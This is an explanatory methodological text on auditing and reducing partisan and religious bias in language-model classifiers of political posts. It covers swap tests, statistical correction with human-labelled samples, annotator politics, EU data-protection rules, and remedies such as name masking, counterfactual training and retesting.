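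This shortcut helps much less on other datasets. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues, 2025) gives the label shares for PStance, a set of 20,914 tweets about Bernie Sanders, Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Always answering "against" would be right 52% of the time, and answering "in favour" for Sanders and "against" for the other two would raise this only to about 55%.

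A high baseline shows only that a classifier could succeed by relying on names. The auditor can look for signs that it does by comparing its accuracy on posts that have their target's usual label with its accuracy on posts that don't. For example, a classifier might recognise 90% of tweets against Hillary Clinton but only 40% of those in her favour. The supportive tweets might just be harder to classify, so a swap test is still necessary. The auditor can also include equal numbers of each label for every target, so that guessing from the name gives no advantage.

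### Errors by political side and writing style

In *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2024) compared how well language models recognise left-leaning and right-leaning stances. They tested seven open models and GPT-3.5 with four prompts on three American datasets: news articles (BASIL), SemEval-2016, and tweets about candidates in the 2016 election (Elections2016). The difference in performance between the two sides was statistically significant in each dataset. Asking the models to reason about a text's political bias before labelling its stance did not remove the difference.

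The direction of the difference is less clear. The models did better on left-leaning stances in the news articles. According to the paper's text, they did better on right-leaning stances in SemEval-2016 and on left-leaning ones in Elections2016, but its table of scores shows the reverse. The left-leaning score is higher for 29 of the 32 combinations of model and prompt on SemEval-2016, and the right-leaning score is higher for 24 of 32 on Elections2016.

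The study's definition of the two sides is also a problem. In SemEval-2016, all the right-leaning stances are "against" something, such as feminism or legal abortion, and all the left-leaning ones are "for" something. A model that predicts "for" too often would therefore seem better at recognising left-leaning views even if it had no political bias. An auditor can avoid this by including both kinds of stance on each side, as Elections2016 does by counting both support for Trump and opposition to Clinton as right-leaning.

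Ng and colleagues found that the gap in performance between the two sides did not differ significantly between models. It depended more on the dataset, so an auditor can't assume that a gap found in other data will appear, or favor the same side, in the text being audited.

Error gaps can also come from how people write, which a test that swaps only names would not reveal. Dubreuil and colleagues tested five models on posts they had sorted automatically by reading difficulty and by dialect. For each group of posts, they measured how often a model recognised a stance that was present, and compared this rate with the rate for the other posts.

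Reading difficulty had the stronger effect. Mistral 7B was up to 40 percentage points less likely to detect opposition to marijuana in simply written posts than in others. Mistral, Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 tended to classify complex posts as supporting Barack Obama, while Falcon 7B did the opposite. The marijuana result rests on only about 180 opposing posts, out of 626 on the subject, spread over four reading levels. Simple and complex posts may also differ in other ways, such as how directly they state an opinion.

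The paper's abstract also highlights a link between African American English and opposition to Trump. In the results, this effect is small and appears mainly in Flan-T5. The dialect labels came from an automatic tool, which identified only 339 tweets as African American English, so the evidence for this stereotype is weak.

### Correcting results with the labelled sample

If the aim is to estimate the share of negative posts about each party, the labelled sample can correct the classifier's result:

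$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{reported share}-\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{share of negative posts caught}-\text{false-positive rate}}$$

For party B, this gives (0.518 − 0.25)/(0.92 − 0.25) = 0.40, which is correct. The correction requires each party's own error rates. Using the average rates for the two parties, 88.5% caught and 17.5% false positives, would give estimates of 31.7% for A and 48.3% for B, widening the false gap from 11.8 points to 16.6.

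Researchers often want to do more than estimate a share, for example to test whether hostility rises before elections. Design-based supervised learning (DSL), a method that Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed, can correct the labels for such an analysis. The classifier labels every post, and people label a random sample. A second model then learns to predict the human label from the classifier's output and other information about the post. To avoid testing this model on its own training data, the researcher splits the posts into several parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others. Finally, each post gets a corrected value:

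$$\tilde{Y}=\hat{g}+\frac{R}{\pi}\,(Y-\hat{g})$$

Here $\hat{g}$ is the prediction, $Y$ is the human label, $R$ is 1 if people labelled the post and 0 otherwise, and $\pi$ is the post's chance of being in the sample.

Let $\hat{g}$ be the classifier's own label, 1 for negative and 0 otherwise. Suppose people label 200 of the 1,000 posts about party B, so $\pi$ is 0.2. A false alarm that people checked gets a value of 1 + 5 × (0 − 1) = −4, while an unchecked one keeps its value of 1. On average, the sample includes 30 of the 150 false alarms, so the false alarms add up to 30 × (−4) + 120 = 0. The 32 negative posts that the classifier missed add up to 32 on average, because a checked one gets a value of 5 and an unchecked one keeps its value of 0. With the 368 negative posts that the classifier caught, the total is 400, or 40% of the posts. A value of −4 doesn't describe an individual post,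 so a moderator can't use the method to decide which posts to remove.

The correction can matter even when a classifier is accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals based on labels that were 90% accurate contained the true value only 40% of the time. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that researchers can't predict which models will lead them to a wrong conclusion, or when.

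The classifier helps more when it is more accurate. On one toxicity dataset, a language model labelled 56.6% of texts correctly, and its estimates of the label shares were off by 34.8 percentage points. With 100 human labels, DSL almost eliminated this bias, but its typical error was still 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On a misinformation dataset, where the model was 77.6% accurate, DSL reduced the typical error from 5.0 to 4.3 points. In the two-party example, with 200 human labels per party from a very large collection, the margin of error for the estimated gap would be about 7 points with the correction and 10 with the human labels alone.

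*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared DSL with prediction-powered inference, which also uses a small labelled sample to correct an analysis of machine labels. In regressions with four explanatory variables, both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. DSL had the smaller error on average, but on one of the four datasets it did worse than the expert labels alone, so the result from those labels is worth reporting alongside the corrected one. The auditor should also save the classifier's probabilities, because *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that using them instead of only the final labels can affect how precise the corrected result is.

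DSL can use an inaccurate classifier, but the human labels must be correct, every post must have had a known, nonzero chance of being chosen for human labelling, and the labelled sample must come from the same collection as the posts in the analysis. A sample from March may not correct errors in posts from a September election campaign, when people discuss different subjects.

### When the human labels are the problem

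Coders' own politics can affect their labels, and so can the party cues they see. Plisiecki and colleagues cite experiments in which coders' ideology and political knowledge influenced their judgments of political stances, and warn that coders may not notice this influence. If coders are too quick to see hostility in posts about one party, a classifier that copies them will look accurate when tested against their labels, and using those labels to correct its results will preserve the bias.

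A post's label can depend on who is on the annotation panel. Suppose 80% of party B's supporters would call a certain post about their party negative, but only 40% of party A's supporters would. In a panel of eight A supporters and two B supporters, the expected share of "negative" votes is 48%. With five of each, it is 60%, so the majority label may change even though each group's opinions are the same.

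A panel balanced by party or religion prevents one side from deciding most labels, but its labels can still be wrong. The auditor must also decide what "balanced" means. In India, for example, equal numbers of Hindus and Muslims would give Muslims much more weight than their share of the population, which may be reasonable when the question is whether a post insults Muslims.

Calculating the error gap separately with each side's labels is more informative. If party B's false-positive rate is 15 points higher than A's with both sides' labels, the annotators' politics probably don't explain the gap. If it is 15 points higher with A supporters' labels but only 2 points higher with B supporters' labels, much of the gap comes from disagreement about what counts as negative. The auditor should therefore keep every individual label, not just the majority vote.

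Many projects send disputed posts to an expert. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends DSL to this situation by using the expert's decisions to correct the ordinary coders' labels, then using those to correct the classifier's results. In tests on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, the method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the posts the expert had reviewed.

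The method works only if the expert also reviews some posts the coders agreed on. This matters especially for political text, because two coders with the same politics may agree on a wrong label. The expert's politics matter too. Chew and Williams define the true label of a subjective text as the one the review procedure would assign, so the method can't correct a bias in that procedure.

Using another language model to label the audit sample does not solve the problem. Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, trained a media-bias classifier on more than 48,000 examples labelled by language models. On two benchmarks, it performed nearly as well as or better than a classifier trained on human labels, but further stress tests revealed weaknesses. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026)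 proposes combining several imperfect measurements when no reliable human labels exist. A bias that all the measurements share can still remain, as it can when other models are used to check GPT-4o's news ratings.

### EU rules on political and religious data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing personal data that reve	political opinions or religious beliefs unless an exception applies. The UK GDPR's *Article 9* (2016) covers the same categories. The exceptions include explicit consent, information that a person has clearly made public, and some scientific research.

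The rule can apply even if an auditor never records an author's party, because a post by an identifiable person may reveal that person's politics. Guessing authors' religion from their names creates more sensitive data. The rule also protects annotators, so an auditor who wants a balanced panel will normally need the annotators' explicit consent to record their party or religion.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to create a new legal basis for bias testing. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Under the Act's *Article 4a*, providers of high-risk AI systems may exceptionally process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI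 has been published*, lists further conditions, including strong security, limits on reuse, and deletion once the provider has corrected the bias.

The Act does not class every opinion classifier as high-risk, but Cuatrecasas notes that the permission also covers providers and deployers (organisations that use a system) of other AI systems and models. The rest of the GDPR still applies to them.

The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. University researchers with such a classifier probably can't rely on Article 4a and would need one of the GDPR's own exceptions. The GDPR may also change. EU governments agreed their position on a separate package of data-law changes on 21 October 2026, according to the German news site netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*, but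 these are still proposals.

Because Article 4a allows sensitive data only when other data are not enough, an auditor should start with swap tests on invented sentences and with real posts sorted by target. Neither method can show whether a classifier makes more mistakes on posts by Muslims than on posts by Hindus. An auditor who has to answer that question has a much stronger case for collecting data on authors' religion.

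## Reducing the dependence on names and testing again

Correcting totals with a human-labelled sample does not change the individual labels. Fixing those requires changing the text, the instructions or the classifier. A customer of a commercial model can edit the input and adjust the output, while a developer can also change the training data and process.

### Telling the model to ignore the party

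The easiest remedy is to add a line to the instructions, but this has done little in published tests. Vallejo Vera and Driggers told their four models not to take the party into account when labelling the Austrian immigration statements. The party still influenced the labels, and the names of the Greens and Social Democrats raised them by more than under the original instructions. The researchers also increased the temperature to 1 and 1.25, in case a setting of zero had made the models repeat a single party-driven answer. The labels became more random, but similar party effects remained.

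In *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried a similar instruction, telling GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B to judge only the text and not to bring in their own attitude to the target. For each target, they calculated the share of texts the model recognised correctly within each stance, then took the standard deviation of those shares. If a model recognises 90% of tweets against Hillary Clinton and 70% of those in her favour, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points. The instruction changed the average standard deviation across targets by less than 2 points in five of six comparisons.

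Adding worked examples with step-by-step reasoning had larger but inconsistent effects. On the SemEval-2016 tweets, the measure fell from 22.6 to 13.5 points for GPT-3.5 and rose from 17.6 to 27.6 for Llama 2. The measure reflects name sensitivity only indirectly, because the tweets about each target differ. Current models follow instructions better than these did, so the extra line is worth trying. An auditor should rely on it only if a swap test shows that it works.

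### Hiding the name

If the party's name is stored with a statement but isn't part of its text, as in a database of speeches, the simplest remedy is to leave it out of the classifier's input. If a name is in the text, the researcher can mask it by replacing it with a placeholder such as "PERSON". Two sentences that differ only in the masked name then become identical, so name sensitivity for that pair is zero, apart from random variation between runs.

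Masking community terms can give sentences identical scores that are still wrong. Garg and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on comments in which one placeholder replaced 35 community terms. The score for "Some people are gay" fell from 0.98 to 0.61, but the score for "Some people are straight" rose from 0.02 to 0.61 and that for "Some people are Muslim" from 0.46 to 0.61. At a threshold of 0.5, the last two became false alarms. "Christian" was not among the replaced terms, so "Some people are Christian" scored only 0.16, and the difference between the Muslim and Christian sentences was slightly larger than before masking.

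Masking can also lower accuracy, because the name of the group is often part of the evidence that a post is hate speech. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues masked group names in hate-speech data, F1 fell from 73.3% to 71.2% on posts from the social network Gab and from 78.5% to 70.9% on posts from a white supremacist forum.

The loss was smaller in a recent test on political text. Sage and Greco (2026), in *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, trained a model to judge whether US presidents had answered interviewers' questions clearly. Average F1 was 0.585 with names, 0.570 with one placeholder for everybody and 0.566 with a separate placeholder for each person. With three training runs per version, these differences are too small to show that masking lowered F1, and there is no sign that it helped. The test did not measure name sensitivity.

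#### What masking removes and what it leaves

In one of Sage and Greco's examples, using the same placeholder for every name turns "John said that Mary Johnson was responsible" into "PERSON said that PERSON was responsible", so the reader can no longer tell whether John blamed himself. Numbered placeholders solve this problem. They also preserve a comparison such as "Person 1 is more honest than Person 2", as long as the instructions identify the target by the same number.

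Numbering doesn't help when the opinion depends on who the person is. "He is like Person 1" could be an insult or a compliment.

Other words in a text may still reveal a name that has been replaced. In posts by three Spanish party leaders, *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* replaced the leaders' names, parties, campaign hashtags and account names, but a post that speaks for the government still fits only Pedro Sánchez, the prime minister. A keyword search for such clues found that 46% of the 1,075 posts in the experiment were implausible under at least one of the three names, and it missed more cases than it caught. The researchers left other politicians' names in place because removing them would have emptied many posts, especially those about corruption.

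The surrounding words can also reveal a masked religious term. Lohia gives the example "She is a Christian, who visits Church." Masking "Christian" achieves little unless the researcher also masks "Church". Auditors can test a mask by having the model predict the hidden name or community. If its predictions are often correct, the remaining words may still reveal what was masked.

### Replacing the name with an invented one

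Replacing a politician's name with a control name, such as "Dennis Whitcomb" for Donald Trump, keeps the sentence natural. In their 2025 audit, Elbouanani and colleagues found that this substitution reduced disagreement between labels and slightly raised accuracy for most combinations of model and language. Of the tests described here, this is the most relevant to politicians' names.

Female names still scored slightly higher than male ones, and Russian and other non-Western names tended to score lower. Because each invented name matched its politician's gender and origin, these differences still affected each politician's scores. Matching names this way suits an experiment that tries to isolate politics. For everyday labelling, it is better to use the same few names for all politicians, as far as grammar allows, so that a Russian politician and an American one get the same replacement.

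The replacements need checking first. The Spanish study queried its model 20 times about each party leader and about three control names. The answers always gave the leader's correct party and never indicated that the model recognised a control name. Repeating this check takes few resources.

#### Averaging over several names

Any single replacement name may itself affect the score, so the researcher can classify each text with several control names and average the scores. If the names' individual effects vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of four has a standard deviation of 0.025. Using four names requires four times as many classifications as using one. None of the tests described here measured how well this works on political text.

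Averaging over real politicians is riskier. Sentence 4 in the earlier worked example scored 0.52 with politician A's name, 0.49 with B's and 0.41 with C's. The average is 0.47, so every version now gets the label "not positive". If the sentence is positive, averaging makes the labels consistent by changing A's correct label to a wrong one.

### Changing the training data

A developer can try to remove the cause instead of hiding the name. Plisiecki and colleagues deleted the 459 texts that mentioned their 24 politicians, less than 6% of the Polish model's training set, and retrained it. The table shows how many points higher each opposition group scored than the governing United Right, after controlling for gender:

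| Opposition group | Bare names, before | Bare names, after | Political sentences, before | Political sentences, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Way (centre-right) | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Confederation | 6.2 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Civic Coalition | 5.8 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| New Left | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

Every gap shrank, but United Right still came last. With 22 politicians, the remaining differences are hard to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.076 for bare names and 0.20 for political sentences). The comparison also uses only one retrained model, and retraining alone can shift scores slightly.

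Plisiecki and colleagues advise against pruning as a remedy. Pruning can't remove associations the model learned in pretraining, and related texts may remain in the training set. For example, theirs still contained tweets about Lech Kaczyński, a former president and the twin brother of the party leader Jarosław Kaczyński. Pruning also deletes correctly labelled examples of how people write about politicians, which a political classifier needs.

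#### Adding swapped copies

The developer can instead keep each text and add copies with other names and the same label. In the earlier Larch Party example, 125 training sentences mentioned the party, and most were negative. If the developer adds 125 copies that say "Elm", the bag-of-words model learns the same weight for both names, −1.10, so swapping them no longer changes the prediction. But the model now gives "The Elm Party meets on Tuesday" a 0.33 probability of being "not negative", so it labels harmless sentences about both parties "negative". The training set also needs more neutral and positive sentences about the parties.

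In practice, copies may not even make the scores equal. In the toxicity experiment by Garg and colleagues, the copies reduced the average score change on harmless comments only from 0.140 to 0.127, and the change on harmless template sentences rose from 0.180 to 0.226.

Each copy must also fit its label. Lohia gives every copy the original's label, even though the method can also replace other words that influence the prediction with their opposites. For example, it turns "He is a polite white man" into "She is a rude black woman". A sentiment classifier trained on such pairs would learn to treat "polite" and "rude" as equivalent.

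### Penalising differences during training

Counterfactual logit pairing changes what the training process rewards. A logit is the classifier's score before its conversion to a probability, like $z$ in the Larch example. Garg and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss whenever a swap changes the logit:

$$\text{Loss}=\sum_{x\in X}J\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{x\in X}\;\underset{x'\in\Phi(x)}{\text{average}}\,\big|g(x)-g(x')\big|$$

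The first sum is the ordinary loss, in which $J$ is large when the predicted probability $f(x)$ is far from the correct label $y$. In the second sum, $g(x)$ is the logit of the original text and $g(x')$ is the logit of a swapped version from the set $\Phi(x)$. To save computing time, the researchers drew one random swap per text at each step instead of computing the full average. $\lambda$ sets how much equal treatment weighs relative to correct labels.

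The logit is −0.69 for "The Larch Party meets on Tuesday" and 0.41 for the Elm version, so the penalty before weighting is 1.10. The ordinary loss for the Larch version happens to be 1.10 as well ($-\ln 0.33 = 1.10$). The total is about 1.15 with $\lambda = 0.05$ and 6.6 with $\lambda = 5$, so the larger weight pushes the two logits together much more strongly during training. Logits also show differences that look smaller as probabilities. If the party "failed to meet", the probabilities are 0.08 and 0.20, but the logits still differ by 1.10.

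Garg and colleagues compared the methods in 2018 on a small neural network, not a modern language model. They also tested community terms that had not been on the training list:

| Method | Average score change, listed terms | Average score change, unlisted terms | Group gap in toxic comments caught | Group gap in harmless comments passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
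| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.039 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.041 |

The first two columns cover harmless comments. All the methods had an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964, so the trade-offs weren't visible in overall performance. Strong logit pairing nearly eliminated name sensitivity for listed terms and made the treatment of harmless comments more equal across groups. But it missed more toxic comments and detected them less equally across groups. The mild penalty improved all four measures, although it only halved the score change for listed terms. No method reduced the score change much for unlisted terms.

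Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues later applied the logit pairing penalty only to swaps that passed their likelihood filter. F1 stayed at 73.3% on the Gab posts and rose from 78.5% to 82.0% on the forum posts, while the average logit change on harmless template sentences fell by more than half. False alarms on news sentences also differed less between groups. But differences between groups in how much hate the classifier caught barely changed on Gab and grew slightly on the forum posts, so logit pairing doesn't remove the need to check missed hate for each group.

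### Correcting the output with a second model

A researcher who can't retrain a large commercial model can train a small model to correct its labels. In Li and colleagues' method, the large model gives a label and its reasons, and the small model reads these together with the text and produces the final label. The small model's training data include human-labelled texts and altered copies of them. Some copies reword the text and target but keep the stance. Others reverse the stance, and therefore the label, which teaches the model that the words expressing an opinion still matter.

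On tweets about Biden, Sanders and Trump, their measure of uneven recognition fell from 5.4 to 3.4 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and from 9.1 to 2.8 for Llama 2. F1 rose from 81.6% to 84.2% for GPT-3.5 and from 79.9% to 85.0% for Llama 2. Much of the gain in F1 probably comes from training on labelled tweets, since a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B model reached 84.8% by itself.

The altered copies mattered most for politicians not in the training data. For GPT-3.5, the average F1 on these politicians was 82.3% without correction. A corrector trained without altered copies lowered it to 79.1%, while one trained with them raised it to 83.8%. A correction that works for known politicians can therefore make predictions worse for new ones.

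There is little evidence on newer models and political text. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* lists masking, name changes and training penalties as possible remedies but does not test them. Removing the partisan direction that Tam found inside Llama 3.1 is another possible remedy that remains untested.

### Are word lists politically neutral?

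Plisiecki and colleagues propose sentiment word lists as an ideologically neutral alternative to trained models. A typical list gives "happy" a positive score and "terrible" a negative one, and a program adds up or averages the scores in a text. The researchers argue that people rate these words separately, without political context, and that anyone can inspect the list for bias. They did not test this claim, and they concede that the lists are much less accurate than trained models.

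If a classifier scores text using a word list, and neither "Larch" nor "Elm" is on the list, swapping the two names can't change the score. The researcher only has to check the list for words that are also names, such as "trump" and "green".

A method that ignores names can still distort a comparison between parties. Suppose a word list scores "crime" and "poverty" as −1 and "families" and "support" as +1. The promise "We will reduce crime and end poverty" gets −2, and "We will support families" gets +2. A party that campaigns on crime will look more negative than one that campaigns on childcare, even if both make only promises. The scores for words such as "socialism" or "border" may also reflect the raters' political reactions to them.

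A word list is therefore useful as a second measurement because it lacks one fault of the trained classifier. If the classifier finds a large difference between parties and the list doesn't, the researcher should read a sample of the texts to find out why. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems, because sarcasm and negation can cause errors in both.

### Retesting after a remedy

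The retest needs names and sentences that the developer did not use in the remedy. The auditor can set aside a quarter of the names and sentences before the developer starts, then report results for these separately from the rest. If sensitivity falls only for the names the developer used, the classifier has learned to ignore those particular names rather than names in general.

Training data can also include texts by or about the politicians in the test set. Sage and Greco's data came from only four presidents. When they put all of each president's answers in either the training set or the set used to choose the best model, F1 on the test set fell from 0.66 to 0.62. This did not fully test unseen speakers, because the final test set was the same in both cases. A stricter design keeps texts by or about some politicians out of every stage before the final test.

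If 200 independent sentences produce no label flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the common rule that the upper 95% confidence limit is 3 divided by the number of trials. A classifier that labels everything "neutral" would also produce no flips, so the auditor also has to compare false-positive and false-negative rates for each party or community before and after the remedy, on the same human-labelled posts.

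Results also go out of date, even if nobody touches the classifier:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | The full swap test and error rates on labelled posts |
| An election changes the government | New office-holders' names, and a fresh sample of posts |
| A party splits, merges or changes its name | Old and new names, and the lists used for masking or training |
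| The classifier moves to a new topic, platform or language | New sentences of that kind, with new human labels |

The last row matters because classifiers of political leaning often fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, as *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* found. Masking lists need particular care after a leadership change. If the list contains the old leader of one party but not the new leader of its rival, masking itself treats the two parties differently.

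A model's training data includes nothing about politicians after its cutoff date. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, simulated readers ranked the three leaders in the same order as survey respondents in every survey up to the model's cutoff of June 2024. From 2025, the match weakened among right-leaning respondents. The researchers ran this model in October and November 2026, shortly before a general election that its training data could not cover.

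Elbouanani and colleagues recommend periodic retesting for this reason, and Vallejo Vera and Driggers advise researchers to report the model's version, the platform and the date of each run. Keeping one set of test sentences unchanged lets the auditor compare results over time. The auditor also needs a second set, written new for each test and never published, in case a later model was trained on the first.
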